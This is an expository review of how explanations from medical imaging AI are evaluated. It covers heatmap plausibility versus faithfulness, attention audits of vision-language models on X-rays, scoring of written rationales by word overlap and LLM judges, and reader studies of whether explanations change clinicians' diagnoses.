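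A heatmap can also mark the right place for the wrong reason. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* concludes that using software to remove the skull from training scans steers networks towards volume features introduced by the processing. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so a heatmap along the brain's edge would look right to a neurologist whether the network had detected shrinkage or a change made by the software.

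### Heatmaps that moved onto brain tumours

Akter and colleagues tested whether a training method that improves the match with experts' markings also improves faithfulness. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing a meningioma (a tumour of the brain's lining), a glioma (a tumour of its supporting tissue) or a pituitary tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 normally and another with Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards heatmaps that follow the image.

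During CGC training, a program crops each slice at random, sometimes flips it, and computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the result. This heatmap should match the original heatmap after the same crop and flip, and it should match the heatmaps of other slices less well. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between slice $i$'s original heatmap, cropped and flipped, and the heatmap computed from the altered slice $j$. The penalty for slice $i$ in a batch of $n$ slices is

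$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.5.$$

With 16 slices in a batch, the penalty is 2.77 if all the heatmaps are equally similar. It falls to 1.39 if each slice has a similarity of 0.9 with its own altered version and 0.1 with the others. The network's total loss is the usual classification loss plus a quarter of the summed penalties. This loss does not use the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn, so Akter and colleagues could use the outlines only for testing.

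The evaluation used insertion and deletion tests, plus a region-removal test that divides each slice into 70 irregular regions and removes them in order of average heatmap value.

| Measure | Better if | Ordinary training | CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heatmap's total value inside the tumour | higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
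| Deletion | lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal | higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Classification accuracy | higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |

Both measures of agreement with the radiologists improved for all three tumour types. Among the faithfulness scores, however, insertion got better, deletion got worse and region removal did not change. Akter and colleagues conclude that developers should not report better localization as better faithfulness.

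The faithfulness scores do not establish that CGC made the heatmaps less faithful. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, as they would if the CGC network were slightly more confident on partly hidden slices, regardless of what its heatmaps marked. Scoring each network while removing patches from the slices in random order would have tested this, but the study reports no such comparison. The scores also varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between the five groups of test patients, which is more than the change of 0.05, and each network had only one random seed.

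This dataset also has a known flaw. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours accurately without any information about the tumours themselves. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They suggest that the radiologists' own knowledge influenced which single slices they picked from the full scans. The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, for instance, so a slice that shows a pituitary tumour well also shows the other structures at that level. A network could classify the image by recognising those structures, without using the tumour.

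Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how well networks could identify a tumour's type from its surroundings. They tested 44 networks, trained on full slices from the same dataset, on masked slices. Balanced accuracy, the share classified correctly averaged across the three tumour types, was about 0.80 to 0.93 with the tumour hidden and 0.36 to 0.48 with only the tumour visible. Guessing would give 0.33. Their four main networks scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on complete slices from patients who were not in the training data.

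These figures need careful interpretation because, as Li and Oluwadare warn, a slice with only the tumour visible is mostly blank and looks nothing like the training images. Hiding the tumour may also leave a hole whose position and shape reveal the tumour's type. The test shows that the networks can do well without the tumour's interior, but not that they ignore it when it is visible.

CGC may have raised the hit rate in Akter and colleagues' study by making the network rely more on the tumour, or by moving the heatmap onto the tumour while the network kept using the surrounding anatomy. In the second case, the heatmaps would be better by the radiologists' standard but more misleading about what the network used. For pituitary tumours, both networks classified about 94 or 95 percent correctly, yet the heatmap's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 7 percent of slices with ordinary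 training and 13 percent with CGC. Hiding the tumour and comparing how much accuracy each network loses would help to separate the two explanations.

### Attention in vision-language models

Vision-language models often come with a heatmap of their attention weights. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited such heatmaps on chest X-rays in *Attention Without Grounding*. They tested MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to give the same answer when a question is reworded. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, Qwen3-VL and CheXagent, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. These are all small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

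#### Control boxes

The first test used 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan scored each attention map against the radiologist's box and three control boxes: the radiologist's box shifted to the side, a box placed at random far away, and a box of random size. If attention favours the finding, the map should score highest against the radiologist's box.

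For the original MedGemma, the true box had the lowest overlap, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for the shifted box, 0.048 for the box of random size and 0.052 for the distant box. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true box runs from 0.031 to 0.044, so the shifted box may not have done better, but there is no sign of a preference for the radiologist's region. The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

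#### Patch-occlusion maps

A second test measured which parts of the X-ray affected the model's answer. The program divided the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded the margin by which the model's chosen answer outscored the alternative. A patch's effect is the original margin minus the margin with that patch covered. The effects of all 256 patches form a patch-occlusion map, which can be compared with the attention map.

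In a small example with four patches, the model answers "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart, with an original margin of 2.0.

| Patch | Attention | Margin when covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart border | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Lower lung | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Shoulder | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Image corner | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the patches in the two columns. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is −0.8, because the patches with the most attention have the least effect.

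On PadChest the correlation was −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, and between −0.050 and −0.168 for the fine-tuned versions of MedGemma, with all confidence intervals below zero. These correlations are weak, and on VinDr-CXR, another set of X-rays with radiologists' boxes, the correlation was slightly positive for MedGemma, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is safer to conclude that attention gave almost no indication of which patches mattered than that it was consistently lower on the important ones.

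The fine-tuned versions provide the audit's best evidence that a model's match with expert markings can improve without its faithfulness improving. On the CheXlocalize X-rays, fine-tuning all of MedGemma's layers raised the hit rate of its attention maps from 7.2 to 42.9 percent. The same version had the most negative correlation on PadChest, −0.168. The two tests used different images, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model with the highest hit rate was also the one whose attention tracked its answers worst.

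#### LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation

LLaVA-RAD was the only model whose attention correlated positively with the occlusion effects on PadChest, at 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. If every effect in the table above were a thousand times smaller, the correlation would still be −0.8, even though covering a patch would hardly change the margin. LLaVA-RAD's attention agrees slightly with the order of effects that almost never change its answer. This agreement also has little to do with the disease, since only 0.5 percent of the occlusion effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes.

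#### The two classifiers used as controls

If every model fails a test, the test may be at fault. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore included two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, as positive controls, or models that should pass. Both models' Grad-CAM heatmaps matched radiologists' outlines on CheXlocalize significantly better than shuffled heatmaps did. In an insertion test, the DenseNet's heatmaps scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order.

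This shows that the outline test can detect a real match, but the contrast with the vision-language models is smaller than the audit suggests. One classifier had a hit rate of 37.5 percent, 12.5 points above its shuffled score. One fine-tuned MedGemma, with a heatmap that combines attention and gradients, reached 39.7 percent, 17.1 points above its shuffled score. The DenseNet's advantage of 0.024 in the insertion test was also no larger than the biggest difference among the vision-language models. Most importantly, the audit reports no patch-occlusion correlation for either classifier, so it does not show how high a good heatmap would score on the test that the vision-language models failed most clearly.

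#### Grey fill and patch size

Healthy lung looks dark on an X-ray, so a grey square placed over it may resemble an opacity. If the model has correctly answered that there is no opacity, covering clear lung could lower its margin by adding a false sign of disease instead of removing evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, which makes it less likely that grey alone produced the result.

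Patch size creates two further problems. On an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each patch covers about 2 centimetres, so a small nodule shares its patch with a lot of normal lung. Qwen3-VL's grid had only 8 by 8 patches, each twice as wide. A large finding, such as an enlarged heart, spans dozens of patches, so covering one leaves the rest visible. A model could depend entirely on the heart's outline while no single patch had much effect, and attention to the heart would then seem misplaced.

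Covering the whole region at once avoids this and needs no heatmap. For CheXagent, whose attention weights were not accessible, the audit compared covering the radiologist's entire box with covering a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering the random region when both were greyed out, and by 0.692 more when both were blurred. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. CheXagent therefore seems to rely on the radiologists' regions in VinDr-CXR but not measurably in PadChest.

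Pathologists can avoid artificial fills because their slides are much larger than the model's input. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) moved a small window across slides of bowel cancer and recorded how a model's risk score changed with the tissue in view. An earlier analysis had suggested that well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered the score, which would make medical sense. In the experiment, however, healthy glands often raised it, and so did immune cells in some places. Grad-CAM also highlighted the glands, but its heatmap could not have shown whether they raised or lowered the score.

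### The case for comparing heatmaps with expert markings

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. That recommendation goes too far, or at least underrates how useful expert markings can be in practice.

Expert markings can expose some shortcuts, as with the dark corners. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* points out that a heatmap on the lesion does not justify trust, but one that clearly falls on an irrelevant region could give a clinician reason to ignore the prediction. Such a heatmap doesn't prove that the model used that region, since the heatmap method may be at fault, but hiding the region is an easy follow-up test. Expert markings cannot expose a shortcut that lies inside the lesion's outline or affects the whole image.

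Clinicians also need an explanation they can check, because they can't inspect a network's weights. With a heatmap, they can look at the marked area and decide whether disease is visible there. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), which drew on a study with clinicians, reports that they use an explanation's plausibility to verify a model's decision and spot possible errors.

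Using a heatmap to check a prediction works only if heatmaps are plausible more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 X-rays, and its heatmap is plausible, meaning it falls where a radiologist would expect the disease, for 72 of the correct predictions and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. A prediction with a plausible heatmap is then right 96 percent of the time (72 of 75), and one with an implausible heatmap 72 percent of the time (18 of 25). Now suppose a developer changes the heatmaps so that 8 of the 10 wrong predictions have plausible ones. The overall match rises from 75 to 80 percent, but predictions are now right 90 percent of the time whether the heatmap is plausible or not, so the heatmap no longer helps to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

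For this reason, the critics of plausibility would keep it as an intermediate step. They suggest training or choosing explanations so that plausible explanations accompany correct decisions. That seems right, and it makes expert markings on the model's errors at least as valuable as the markings on its successes that most studies collect.

Faithfulness tests also have faults. Their results depend on the fill, the patch size and the order of removal, and Akter and colleagues got three different answers from three of them. An expert's outline at least stays the same when the model changes, although another expert might draw it differently. Plausibility and faithfulness sometimes agree. In Lago and colleagues' synthetic mammograms, Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what each contributes, scored higher on both than Eigen CAM, which summarises the strongest patterns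 in the feature maps. Lago and colleagues still advise measuring the two separately.

### Claims that a match can support

If a heatmap matches expert markings clearly better than control boxes, that supports the claim that it helps to locate the finding. This is enough for some purposes. A radiologist who wants help finding a possible nodule may not care whether the heatmap shows what the classifier used, and would also welcome a separate detection program.

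A match with expert markings can also support a limited claim about the network. If the network was not trained on outlines, and the heatmap method depends on the network's weights, a match well above the controls suggests that the network's features respond differently at the lesion. The diagnosis may still depend on something else. For example, a brain tumour network could have features that respond to tumours but still classify them mainly by the surrounding anatomy.

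To claim that the model relied on the lesion, developers need to intervene on the image. They can hide the lesion, hide a control region of the same size, and compare the effects on the model's output, preferably using more than one kind of fill. To claim that the model does not also use a shortcut, they have to hide or change the shortcut too, so they can test only for shortcuts they have thought of.

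Once such tests show that a model relies on the lesion, expert outlines become a reasonable way to compare heatmap methods on that model, because a faithful heatmap should then fall mostly on the lesion.

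## How are written explanations judged?

A program can compare a heatmap with an expert's outline by counting pixels. Written rationales are harder to score because many wordings can be right. For the pneumothorax in the first section, one radiologist might write "a thin line runs parallel to the chest wall" and another "the edge of the lung is visible". A sentence can also be true but irrelevant. For example, a normal-sized heart on the same X-ray is no reason to diagnose a collapsed lung. Even a true and relevant finding may have played no part in the prediction, for example if the classifier relied on the chest drain instead.

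Most scoring methods compare the text with a reference that an expert wrote or approved. A good one can handle different wordings and irrelevant statements, but it measures only plausibility. Many of these methods come from research on automatic radiology reports, which state findings but often leave out the reasons for them.

### Counting shared words

The simplest scores count the words that a text shares with the reference. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's sequences of N words that also occur in the text. BLEU instead takes the share of the text's sequences that occur in the reference, averages over sequences of different lengths, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference.

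The table shows how two sentences score against the example reference "there is no air outside the left lung". BLEU here uses single words and pairs of words.

| Sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| there is air outside the left lung | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| the left side shows no pneumothorax | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The upper sentence differs from the reference only by the missing "no", so it reports a pneumothorax that the reference rules out. It still scores far higher than the lower sentence, which agrees with the reference.

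*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) cites "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion" as phrases that word-overlap scores wrongly treat as different. The phrases may be interchangeable in a report, but in an explanation the blunted angle (a rounding of the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall) is the evidence and the effusion is the conclusion. If a score accepted either phrase in place of the other, a model could justify "effusion" by restating it.

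Word overlap carries some information about the quality of long texts. *CRIMSON* (2026) compares automatic scores with the number of significant errors that radiologists counted in 50 reports. Across four comparisons, the rank correlation was between 0.13 and 0.52 for BLEU and between 0.54 and 0.67 for ROUGE-L, which uses the longest shared sequence. A report with many errors probably differs from the reference in many words, but a rationale is often a single sentence, and one "no" can reverse its meaning.

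### Splitting the text into claims

Claim-level scoring splits the model's explanation and the reference into single claims and matches them by meaning. Suppose the reference for an X-ray contains three claims: the edge of the right lung is visible, there are no lung markings beyond it, and the heart is pushed to the left. A model writes: "The right lung edge is visible, with no lung markings beyond it. A rib is broken, and the heart is of normal size."

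The first two of the model's four claims match the reference. Precision, the share of the model's claims that match, is 2/4 = 0.50. Recall, the share of the reference's claims that the model found, is 2/3 = 0.67. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} = 0.57.$$

Neither the broken rib nor the normal heart size is in the reference, so both lower precision equally, even if the broken rib is invented and the heart size is correct. Precision also depends on how the text is split into claims. If the lung edge and the missing markings in the model's text counted as one claim, precision would fall to 1/3.

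A program that matches claims by meaning can wrongly pair claims that merely concern the same thing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, therefore forbid any match between statements that cannot both be true, so "effusion" gets no credit for "no effusion". They tested this on 599 sets of texts, each with one rewording that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. Their method scored the correct rewording higher in 597 sets.

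F1 also gives every claim the same weight. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) instead grades each finding by urgency. If a doctor ordered a scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, leaving "no pulmonary embolism" out of the report is a critical error. Radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies confirmed 98.5 percent of its matches and 93.6 percent of the errors it counted.

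Deciding which errors matter may be harder to automate. In a separate test, Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors into CT reports, all intended to be clinically significant. Radiologists logged 1,582 errors in the resulting texts and rated only 29 percent of them significant. Some of the logged errors may not have been planned, but the gap suggests that a language model's choice of significant errors can differ a lot from a radiologist's.

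### A judge checked against a pathologist

Researchers now often use a large language model to decide whether two claims match. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that distinguish types of tumour on microscope slides. Its method, SCOPE, calculates how much each of 989 terms for visible tissue features contributes to the classifier's score. GPT-5.2 turns the weighted terms into one to three sentences about a whole class of tumour. In a separate step, GPT-5.2 splits those sentences into claims and compares them with a reference drawn from the medical literature and approved by a pathologist.

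SCOPE's average F1 over 11 tumour classes was 0.50. To check the judge, a pathologist graded 47 explanations by the same claim-level procedure. The pathologist's scores correlated with the judge's at 0.81 for precision, 0.83 for recall and 0.87 for F1.

With 47 explanations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the last figure is roughly 0.77 to 0.92, so the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the 47 came from several methods, one of which did no better than randomly chosen terms, and a high correlation is easier to get when quality varies so widely. Correlation also ignores constant error, so a judge that always added 0.2 to the pathologist's score would have a correlation of 1. The result supports using the judge to separate good methods from bad ones, but is weaker evidence that it can detect small differences. When Lazard and colleagues repeated the writing and judging 20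 times from the same terms, the F1 for lobular breast cancer had a standard deviation of 0.18.

The classifiers behind SCOPE had an average AUROC of 0.95, far better than an F1 of 0.50 might suggest. The classifiers may have used real signs that the references omit, or SCOPE may have misreported what they used. The judge can't distinguish these two possibilities because it is given only the two texts.

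### DermBench

Other judges rate a whole text on a fixed scale. In *Towards Trustworthy Dermatology MLLMs*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2025) built DermBench from 4,000 skin photographs, each paired with a reference narrative that leads from the visible signs to the diagnosis. Language models drafted the narratives after being given the correct diagnosis. Dermatologists then scored each draft from 0 to 5 on six dimensions and revised it until it deserved a 5 on all of them. When a new model is tested, a language model compares its narrative with the reference and scores it on the same six dimensions.

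In *Supplementary Information of A Multimodal Large Reasoning Model*, Shen, Chen and colleagues define the points on the scale. For reasoning coherence, a 5 means a clear path from findings to conclusion without contradictions, a 3 means the main steps are understandable but have gaps, and a 1 means there is no meaningful clinical argument.

The team also trained DermEval, a model that scores a narrative from the photograph without a reference. To validate both methods, the team had nine models each describe 500 photographs, and dermatologists scored the resulting 4,500 narratives on all six dimensions, for a total of 27,000 ratings. The table gives the average distance between the automatic scores and the dermatologists' scores.

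| Dimension | What it measures | DermBench | DermEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | diagnosis and main findings | 0.251 | 0.117 |
| Safety | risk if a patient followed the text | 0.314 | 0.230 |
| Medical groundedness | agreement with medical knowledge | 0.369 | 0.176 |
| Clinical coverage | completeness | 0.456 | 0.152 |
| Reasoning coherence | logic of the argument | 0.412 | 0.236 |
| Description precision | clarity and correct terms | 0.377 | 0.147 |

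The mean deviations are 0.36 for DermBench and 0.18 for DermEval. The paper's abstract gives them as 0.251 and 0.117, but those figures are for accuracy alone. All scores were whole numbers, so if DermBench was never off by more than one point, it differed from the dermatologists on about 36 percent of ratings.

An average error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the experts' scores vary. If dermatologists gave 70 percent of narratives a 4 and the rest a 3 or a 5, a judge that always answered 4 would have an error of only 0.30. This is a bigger concern for description precision, where eight of the nine models had average DermBench scores between 3.3 and 4.5, than for accuracy, where the nine averages ranged from 1.2 to 3.1. Shen and colleagues list double scoring by physicians as future work, so there is no figure for how much two dermatologists' scores would differ.

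### Fluent text and shared errors

A judge may give high scores to text that only looks medical. *MedXplain-VQA* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations partly on their medical vocabulary and clinical structure. Its full system reached 0.683, against 0.378 for a baseline, but a false explanation in good medical prose could also do well on vocabulary and structure. The paper leaves validation by medical experts to future work. Longer text can also score higher. Corbière and colleagues report that when another team trained a model to score well on GREEN, a language-model judge of radiology reports, GREEN rewarded reports that were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

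As a random baseline, Lazard and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 randomly chosen terms and had it write them up in the same style as the real explanations. These texts had an average F1 of only 0.09, so fluent writing alone did little to raise the score. The figure was 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer, however, so a score of 0.3 would mean much less for that class than for most others.

A model can score well with vague statements when its explanations are compared with a reference text. *WeNLEX* found that most of the rationales extracted from chest X-ray reports cite "lung opacity", so a model that always wrote those two words would often match the reference.

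A judge can also share the errors of the model it scores. If both associate a sign with the wrong disease, the judge may accept the mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that language models may favour their own outputs, which can distort a comparison even when overall agreement with physicians looks high. In the pathology study, GPT-5.2 both wrote and judged the explanations for every method, so its dual role probably affected the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

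The overlap is greater in *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tests the skin model SkinGPT-R1 on DermBench. The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1 as the judge to reduce self-scoring bias. But DeepSeek-R1 had also put SkinGPT-R1's training rationales into their final form, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had described the photographs for both those rationales and DermBench's references. SkinGPT-R1 scored 4.3 on DermBench and 4.1 with DermEval, but five dermatologists gave it an average of 3.6 on 1,000 other cases. Some of the gap may come from the difference in cases rather than from the judge.

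In the original validation, DermBench's and DermEval's average scores for each of the nine models were typically within 0.05 of each other. For MedGemma 1.5, which was not among the nine, the scores were 2.6 and 3.6. Unless one of these scores is a misprint, at least one judge was badly wrong about a model on which nobody had checked it.

Agreement also depends on the judge's task. In *GRASP* (2026), a language model judged only whether two answers to a question about a medical image meant the same thing. Two physicians labelled 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 179. The model matched them on 168 of those, or 93.9 percent, but agreement fell to 78.3 percent on pairs chosen for their small differences. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five language-model judges with clinicians on broader judgments. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven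 criteria. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, which seems right because a judge that recognises a wrong diagnosis may still miss unsafe advice.

Experts may not agree well enough to serve as a standard. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which used patient measurements over time instead of images, four experienced clinicians compared pairs of explanations for 50 cases. Over the whole set, the clinicians' majority preferences were in the same direction as a language-model judge's, but their agreement with one another on single cases was close to chance. Kappa was 0.04 for reasoning, 0.18 for whether a clinician could act on the explanation, and −0.06 for faithfulness. The low agreement on faithfulness is unsurprising if Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't judge it by inspection, and a language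 model that reads the same text can't judge it either.

### Testing an explanation as a prediction

Schirris and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that needs no reference text. They define an explanation as a written hypothesis about what the classifier does. A good explanation should let someone who has never seen the classifier predict its output on new images.

They tried this on the bowel cancer model from the previous section. GPT-4o first described each patch of tissue. It was then given its own description and an explanation of the classifier, and predicted whether the risk score would be high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The team merged these answers into high and low and compared them with the classifier's output on 132 patches from 15 slides. They repeated the test on patches with more extreme scores, which should be easier to predict.

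| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 81 more extreme | 29 most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, lymphocytes lower it | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Detailed explanation from earlier analyses | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The nonsense explanation, which was about camels, stayed near chance and the reversed one fell well below it, which shows that GPT-4o followed the explanation it was given instead of predicting the risk from its own medical knowledge. However, the test could not distinguish the detailed explanation from the one-line version. On all 132 patches, the best explanations scored only 0.07 above the nonsense one, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 on each figure. A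 low score may also result from GPT-4o misdescribing the tissue, a problem that Schirris and colleagues expected better models to reduce.

A wrong explanation can also lead to correct predictions. Suppose someone claims that the drain-reading classifier reports a pneumothorax whenever the lung edge is visible. Predictions based on this claim would usually be right for ordinary X-rays from that hospital, because most patients with a visible lung edge also have a drain. The test can reveal the mistake only if it includes X-rays with a visible lung edge and no drain, or a drain and no visible lung edge.

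Vision-language models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, allow a more direct test. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Basu (2026) changes a clinically meaningful detail in the model's reasoning, feeds the altered text back and checks whether the answer changes. If the question is about side and the answer stays the same after "left" is changed to "right" in the reasoning, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may follow whatever text it is given.

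### Where experts are still needed

Once experts have approved the references and checked the judge, it can grade further explanations without more of their time. After a pathologist approved 11 short references and graded 47 explanations, Lazard and colleagues could compare several methods, three underlying image models and term banks of different sizes. Few pathologists would have had time to grade all those results by hand.

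DermBench moved much more of the work to the start. Its 4,000 references required at least 24,000 expert scores, plus revisions, and validation then required 27,000 ratings. That work is worthwhile if many developers use the benchmark, but the results for MedGemma 1.5 suggest that experts should recheck the judges on a sample from each new kind of model. Some studies still have experts rate the models directly, as radiologists did for CheXthought.

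Automatic scoring against a reference helps least when an explanation might be new. Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 26 tasks where the classifier predicts a molecular property of a tumour, and produced 34 descriptions of tissue features that might indicate these properties. For most of the properties, little is known about what the tissue should look like, so a judge has no established reference. Pathologists no longer have to write the descriptions, but they still have to choose which ones are worth studying and test them on new patients. A prediction test could show whether a description fits the classifier, but not whether the features it names are related to the disease.

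## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether a rationale helps them diagnose patients, because an automatic judge just compares the rationale with a reference text. Such experiments are uncommon. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies, of which 16 included a structured assessment by human readers. Only one measured clinicians' trust. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers 20 studies, of which 15 did not mention explanations and none tested whether explanations changed a decision.

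### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Suppose radiologists correctly diagnose 70 percent of X-rays unaided and 79 percent with a classifier's prediction and heatmap. The prediction might have helped just as much without the heatmap. Researchers therefore have clinicians decide first unaided, then with the prediction, and finally with both the prediction and the explanation. If the radiologists get 78 percent right with only the prediction, the heatmap added 1 percentage point.

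If every stage uses the same images, clinicians have already seen each image twice when the explanation appears, and they may do better simply because they have had more time to look. To rule this out, researchers can vary the order of the stages, leave several weeks between readings, or assign each clinician at random to a single condition. Random assignment requires many more clinicians because the groups will also differ in skill.

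The experiment also needs cases that the model gets wrong, with results reported separately for them. A model that is right 90 percent of the time makes only one or two errors in 16 images. Researchers can include more errors, but the model then looks worse than it is, and clinicians may become more suspicious of it than they would be at work.

### Appropriate reliance

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines appropriate reliance as following the model when it is better than the clinician and ignoring it when it is worse. Under-reliance is ignoring the model when it is better, and over-reliance is following it when it is worse. Clinicians in the study estimated gestational age, the age of a pregnancy, from ultrasound images. In the examples below, the true age is 200 days.

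| Clinician's first estimate | Model's estimate | Clinician's final estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 195 | 195 | Appropriate reliance |
| 205 | 230 | 205 | Appropriate reliance |
| 180 | 195 | 180 | Under-reliance |
| 205 | 230 | 230 | Over-reliance |

This definition depends on the choice to follow the model, regardless of how accurate the final estimate is. If a clinician first estimates 190 days, the model predicts 212, and the clinician settles on 201, the final estimate could be nearly perfect and still count as over-reliance because the model was further from the truth than the clinician's first estimate.

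For yes-or-no diagnoses, write $q$ for the share of cases on which the model is right, $a$ for how often clinicians agree with it when it is right, and $b$ for how often they agree when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)(1-b).$$

Suppose a model is right in 80 percent of cases ($q = 0.8$), and clinicians agree with it 85 percent of the time when it is right ($a = 0.85$) and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong ($b = 0.60$). The clinicians are then right in 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76, or 76 percent, of cases. If an explanation makes them agree 5 percentage points more often, whether the model is right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79, or 79 percent. Yet they are no better at telling good predictions from bad ones, and they misdiagnose more of the patients on whom the model is wrong. An increase in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that clinicians understood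 or checked the explanation.

### Small average gains, large differences between clinicians

Three experiments that used all three stages found that the prediction helped a good deal and the explanation added little.

| Task | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or harmless mole (balanced accuracy) | 116 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
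| Brain tumours on MRI (accuracy) | 35 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Gestational age (average error) | 10 | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) tested a system trained on dermatologists' explanation labels to detect known signs of melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin. If the system finds at least two signs, it predicts melanoma, then names the signs and outlines them on the image. Seeing the prediction significantly raised clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 percentage points, but that increase could easily be chance (P = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the prediction alone, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

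Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when they saw its explanations, in 79.5 percent of cases compared with 77.1 percent without them. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0 to 67.9 percent. This second increase was not statistically significant, but an increase would be expected if the explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with the system without helping them tell when it was wrong.

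*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies, including the brain tumour experiment. In that experiment, each neurosurgeon read 25 scans, and the explanations were heatmaps. Of the decisions they changed because of a heatmap, 31 percent changed for the worse.

The model in the gestational age study explains its predictions by showing parts of earlier ultrasound images that resemble the new one. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 images at each stage. The effect size (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the results) was 1.47 for the prediction and 0.26 for the explanation. The share of estimates showing appropriate reliance did not change significantly, going from 65.8 to 69.2 percent.

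Individual reactions varied widely around these averages. One participant agreed with the model on 49 percent of images before seeing explanations and 98 percent afterwards, while another went from 97 to 69 percent. Participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error. Because there were only ten participants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use them to choose which staff should see explanations.

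The task was also unusual because sonographers normally measure the fetus to estimate its age, and here they had to judge by eye. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of the sonographers would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates. Nicolson and colleagues were surprised that the sonographers did not defer to the model more often.

Results may be weaker still in ordinary practice. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in an emergency department where 45 physicians saw an accurate model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.

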